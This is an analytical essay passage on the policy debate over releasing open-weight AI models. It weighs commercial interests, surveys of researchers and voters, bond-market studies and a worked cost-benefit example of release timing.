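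They recommend making that decision by overall judgement. A developer should consider what people could do with the model, who might misuse it and where, and whether society could absorb the harm. The same model might be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but not in one that doesn't. But published weights reach both countries on the same day, and the framework does not specify which country's defences should count.

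## Why the camps stay apart, and whether that is what slows policy

Experts from both camps can agree that developers should test powerful models, but not on which result should stop a release. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, tried early on to explain such disagreements. They wrote in the year of GPT-2, mainly about tools for faking text, voices and video, and thought people differed over four things:

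- how much they value openness in research compared with caution
- how large they think the risks are, both of misuse and of a few groups controlling the technology
- whether limits on release can work when someone else may develop the same thing
- whether the field will need release procedures later, even if it can do without them now

Ovadya and Whittlestone warned that treating release as a yes-or-no question could polarise the debate. They listed options for what a developer publishes, when (for example, only after someone else has replicated the work) and for whom, and hoped that discussing these would keep people from splitting into camps. Developers have since tried several of the options and the camps formed anyway, so a lack of alternatives cannot be the main cause of the split. The list also leaves out money, which each camp often uses to explain the other's views.

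### Commercial interest

Companies that sell access to closed models have a lot to lose from open ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies which found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of equal ability. Companies that sell chips or rent out computers earn money whoever made the model, so cheap models can bring them customers. This fits Nvidia's decision to publish the July 2026 letter. But open releases do not always help Nvidia. In January 2025 its shares lost a record $589 billion in value after DeepSeek released R1, because investors began to question how much companies were spending on AI.

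Meta changed its position several times. It first tried to remove the leaked LLaMA weights from the internet, then published Llama 2 a few months later. In July 2024 Zuckerberg argued that openness suited Meta because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 Meta kept the weights of a new model, Muse Spark, private. In July 2026 it signed the letter defending open weights. A company loses little by releasing its weights while it is behind its rivals and sells no models, so self-interest explains much of this record. Safety concerns could explain some of it too, since more capable models carry more risk, and Zuckerberg gave safety as his reason in 2025.

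Lobbying records give limited evidence of companies' positions on open-source AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's count of Aleph Alpha's meetings with German officials shows that the company had access, but not what it said about open weights. American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on, but not necessarily which side it took.

Share prices could show whether closed developers lose when someone publishes an open model. Björkegren examined share prices and bonds around 47 model releases, 23 open and 24 closed, between late 2022 and 2025. For each kind of release, Björkegren added up the daily changes relative to the general trend, from 15 trading days before the release to 15 after, and used a regression to separate the effects of releases that were close together.

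The clearest result was for 30-year US government bonds. Their yield, the return investors demand for holding them, fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), although the rise around open releases is less certain on its own. The models' quality did not explain the pattern, and neither did whether an open model came from China.

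Björkegren suggests several explanations. Open models may lead more firms to borrow and invest, or investors may expect these models to bring faster growth or even a greater risk of catastrophe. Developers also choose their release dates, so something else may have moved the bond market at those times. Share prices varied too much to show who gains. In 2023 and 2024 the shares of Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon all did worse around open releases than around closed ones, but many of these differences were not statistically significant, and some disappeared when Björkegren added later releases. The study therefore suggests that investors see an economic difference between open and closed models, but it does not suggest that money determines anyone's position.

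Commercial interest also doesn't explain several things companies did. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which might have burdened its open rivals, and both OpenAI and Google signed the July letter. It explains even less about the views of people with nothing to sell. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, 77% of them at universities or research organisations. Most thought that advanced models should be open source.

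*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 51 specialists, mostly in AI safety and governance, whether they agreed with the more cautious statement that leading laboratories should not open-source powerful models unless they could demonstrate that doing so was sufficiently safe. About 84% agreed and 14% disagreed, roughly three times the average disagreement across the survey's 50 statements. Laboratory employees' answers did not differ significantly from those of people at universities and non-profits. One would expect a difference if employers' interests determined opinions, but a survey this small could have detected only a very large one. The laboratories also included Meta, whose interests differed from those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

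### Concentrated power and misuse

Advocates of open release and advocates of restriction evidently don't divide neatly into people who mainly fear concentrated power and people who mainly fear misuse. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their biggest worry. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers and concentrated power in 3.9%, or at most 9% if answers about profit motives and technology companies are included. So researchers worried about misuse at least as often as about corporate power, yet most of them wanted open models. The survey does not report whether views on openness differed between people who named misuse and people who named concentrated power, which would be a more direct test.

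The fear of concentrated power can also lead to opposite conclusions. Mozilla's signatories worried about a few American companies, while Dario Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government with the strongest models. They disagree about whose power is more dangerous and whether publishing weights would limit or increase it. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggested that an outside body could manage standard release practices, which might reduce misuse without giving a few research groups more control. That would satisfy people who distrust only companies, but not those who also distrust regulators.

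### Today's models and future ones

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for restricting some releases, accepts that published weights have clear benefits and can help safety research. It bases its case on what models will "eventually" be able to do, such as give amateurs the help of an expert virologist. Someone thinking about current models could agree with all of this and still oppose a restriction now.

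The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues offers some evidence that expectations matter. Just over half of the respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, was inevitable, and about a quarter disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or controlling AI, compared with 1% of those who did not. But people who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting very powerful AI doesn't reliably make people cautious. The researchers did not report whether this expectation changed respondents' views on open source.

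The camps did not move closer together as the predicted abilities arrived, which suggests that they disagreed about more than timing. After GLM-5.3, they argued about whether any harm had followed. Ovadya and Whittlestone explain why a period without obvious harm persuades some people and not others. Before a new technique causes lasting harm, malicious people have to notice it, make it usable and find it worth the effort. Face2Face, which changes a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone making it into an easy product. One person could take those three years as evidence that the technique was safe, while another could think it had only been too difficult to use.

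Experts also disagree when a question assumes that a model is dangerous. In a 2025 poll that Björkegren mentions, experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to make weapons of mass destruction. Some may have objected to a ban rather than to withholding the models, or doubted that a ban would work.

### What "open source" means to people

Open-source software has a good reputation, which the term "open source" carries over to AI. That reputation makes open-washing worthwhile, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) also notes. The term also causes trouble for advocates of restriction. When they propose limits on "open-source AI" but mean only the weights of a few powerful models, volunteers working on harmless projects may reasonably think the proposal would apply to them.

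It also makes polls hard to interpret. In *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) admits that its September 2023 poll left out the word "weights" because most people would not know it. Aaronson cited this poll when criticising NTIA's consultation. In October 2023, OpenUK, which represents Britain's open technology sector, published a survey of business professionals that seemed to find the opposite of AIPI's result (Angert, 2023, in *Research*).

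| Survey | Who answered | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, spring 2023 | 51 experts, mostly in AI safety and governance | 84% against open-sourcing powerful models unless developers can show it is safe enough |
| AIPI, September 2023 | 1,118 American voters | 47% against open-sourcing powerful models, 23% in favour |
| Angert, October 2023 | Business professionals | 75% want language models to be open |
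| O’Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 4,260 AI researchers | Most want advanced models to be open source |

AIPI favours caution and OpenUK promotes openness, and each got a result that suited it. They asked different people about different things, so the results could both be honest. An AIPI poll in June 2024 again suggested that voters were sceptical of open-source AI, according to TIME. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

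The two expert surveys may not conflict either. Someone could want advanced models to be open source in general and still want developers to show first that a powerful one is safe. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of published code and data, and others of weights. In a better survey, researchers would ask half the respondents about "open source" and the other half about weights that anyone can download, and would tell both groups how powerful the models were.

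### Social media

Sharp accusations usually get more attention on social media than careful distinctions, and some of the most bitter quarrels over open models took place there. But there seems to be no study of whether posts about motives spread further in this dispute than posts about evidence. People also make such accusations without social media, as when two senators questioned Meta's motives in a formal letter in 2023.

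O'Donovan and colleagues argue that technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate and make it simpler than researchers' views. Only about 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is limited evidence, because people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first, but it suggests that someone who knows the debate only from its loudest participants would misjudge what most researchers think about.

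### An illustrative calculation

Two people can want the same things, trust each other and still disagree about a release. In an invented example, Anna and Ben are deciding whether to publish a model. They agree that publishing it would bring $1 billion of benefits, but would cause $1 trillion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. Anna puts the chance that it is dangerous at 1 in 10,000, and Ben puts it at 1 in 100.

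They could also wait a year for a test that shows for certain whether the model is dangerous. Waiting would reduce the benefits to $800 million, because people would have the model for less time.

| Choice | Expected value for Anna | Expected value for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | $1 billion − $100 million = $900 million | $1 billion − $10 billion = −$9 billion |
| Never publish | $0 | $0 |
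| Wait a year and publish only if the model passes the test | About $800 million | $792 million |

Anna should publish now and Ben should wait. Both have reasoned correctly, and no hidden motive is needed to explain why they differ. If they had to publish now or never, they should publish whenever the chance of disaster was below 1 in 1,000, because the $1 billion gain is a thousandth of the $1 trillion loss. The option of waiting lowers that limit to about 1 in 5,000. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 2,000 should therefore wait for the test, but would publish without that option.

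Waiting is valuable here because release is permanent, a property Ovadya and Whittlestone call an "access ratchet". If the developer could withdraw every copy before any harm occurred, it could release the model at once, run the test afterwards, and withdraw the model if it failed.

Real tests miss some dangerous models, so Anna and Ben still disagree even after they have the same evidence. Suppose the test detects only half of all dangerous models. Anna was ready to publish before the test began, but even if the model passed, Ben would still put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 200 and should refuse to publish. The test would have to detect at least 92% of dangerous models to change his mind.

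*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for decisions based on rigorous cost-benefit analysis instead of ideology, and Özcan and colleagues also reject ideology as a basis for deciding. Anna and Ben have done such an analysis and still disagree. Even if they agreed on the probability, they might disagree on how much risk is acceptable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the benefits of less capable models may likewise outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

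The example leaves out rivals. If another company were about to publish an equally dangerous model, waiting would prevent much less harm, which would weaken Ben's case for it. It is also hard to know how many real disagreements resemble this one, because none of these surveys asked people in both camps to estimate the probability of harm from the same release.

### Other reasons for slow policy

Polarisation is only one possible reason why governments have done little about open weights. Uncertainty would slow them down even if nobody had taken sides. Ovadya and Whittlestone pointed out that research often advances so gradually that there is no clear moment when it becomes dangerous, and that two harmless pieces of work can be dangerous together. Those two problems alone would make it hard for legislators to set a threshold. In 2024 the NTIA had good grounds for saying that it lacked the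 evidence to justify restrictions. Uncertainty explains less of the inaction in 2026. Several outside testers confirmed GLM-5.3's hacking ability that year, but they had not shown how much harm the model was causing, and there was still no agreed threshold for open-weight models.

Conflicting interests also matter, and would remain even if everyone argued politely. Companies stand to gain or lose a lot of money, and voters want things that may be incompatible. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a September Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and perhaps falling behind other countries.

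Interests and polarisation are hard to separate, because a company threatened by a bill has a reason to encourage the idea that its critics are acting in bad faith. Some evidence suggests that voters did not easily accept this idea. In AIPI's 2023 poll, 68% thought companies that asked for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public, and 31% thought they were acting out of self-interest.

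General deadlock in Congress is the third alternative explanation, and a strong one for American federal law. Voters are less divided than politicians. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 78% of likely voters preferred compulsory safety measures for the most advanced models, while 8% preferred no regulation. Support for the measures was 82% among Democrats and 77% among Republicans. Voters also preferred compulsory safety measures to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. AIPI wrote the options, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. But a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC also found that worries about AI crossed party lines (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

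The progress of a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies helps to show whether Congress is slow because of the dispute over openness or for other reasons. The bill does not concern the publication of weights, and its sponsors come from both parties. In AIPI's June poll, 69% of respondents supported it and 14% opposed it, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and Congress was still considering it at the time of the poll. If even this bill moves slowly, the dispute over open models is probably not the main reason Congress has not passed a law about them.

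Other legislatures, in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, passed AI laws while many of the same companies and campaigners were arguing about openness, so polarisation alone doesn't stop legislation. It may have more effect on what the laws leave out. None of them specifies when a developer must withhold a model's weights, which is the question the camps fight over most. But the evidence on that question is also the weakest, and companies have the most at stake in it, so polarisation, weak evidence and industry interests could each explain the gap. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare proposals that had equally uncertain evidence and were equally costly to industry but attracted different amounts of hostility, though there seems to be no such study.

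### When opposition helps

Delay can improve policy. People who believe a bill threatens their work read it more closely than others do, and legislators who expect opposition have reason to draft carefully. Criticism of SB 1047, for example, led the legislature to fix several of its clauses. Opposition can also stop a rule that would have become outdated, such as one based on the number of weights in a model.

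This is a good defence of opposition but a weaker one of polarisation. Legislators can fix a faulty clause once someone points it out, but they can do little about an accusation that they secretly want to destroy open-source AI. Opponents who refuse every version of a bill also give its sponsors less reason to make concessions, and if their campaign is strong enough, they can block good laws as well as bad ones.

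Legislators who wait can learn from new evidence, just as Ben can, but developers keep publishing models in the meantime, and later rules cannot undo those releases. Waiting may also hurt advocates of open release. Ovadya and Whittlestone noted in 2019 that some organisations were already withholding research on their own judgement, and thought that better release procedures could lead them to publish more of it.
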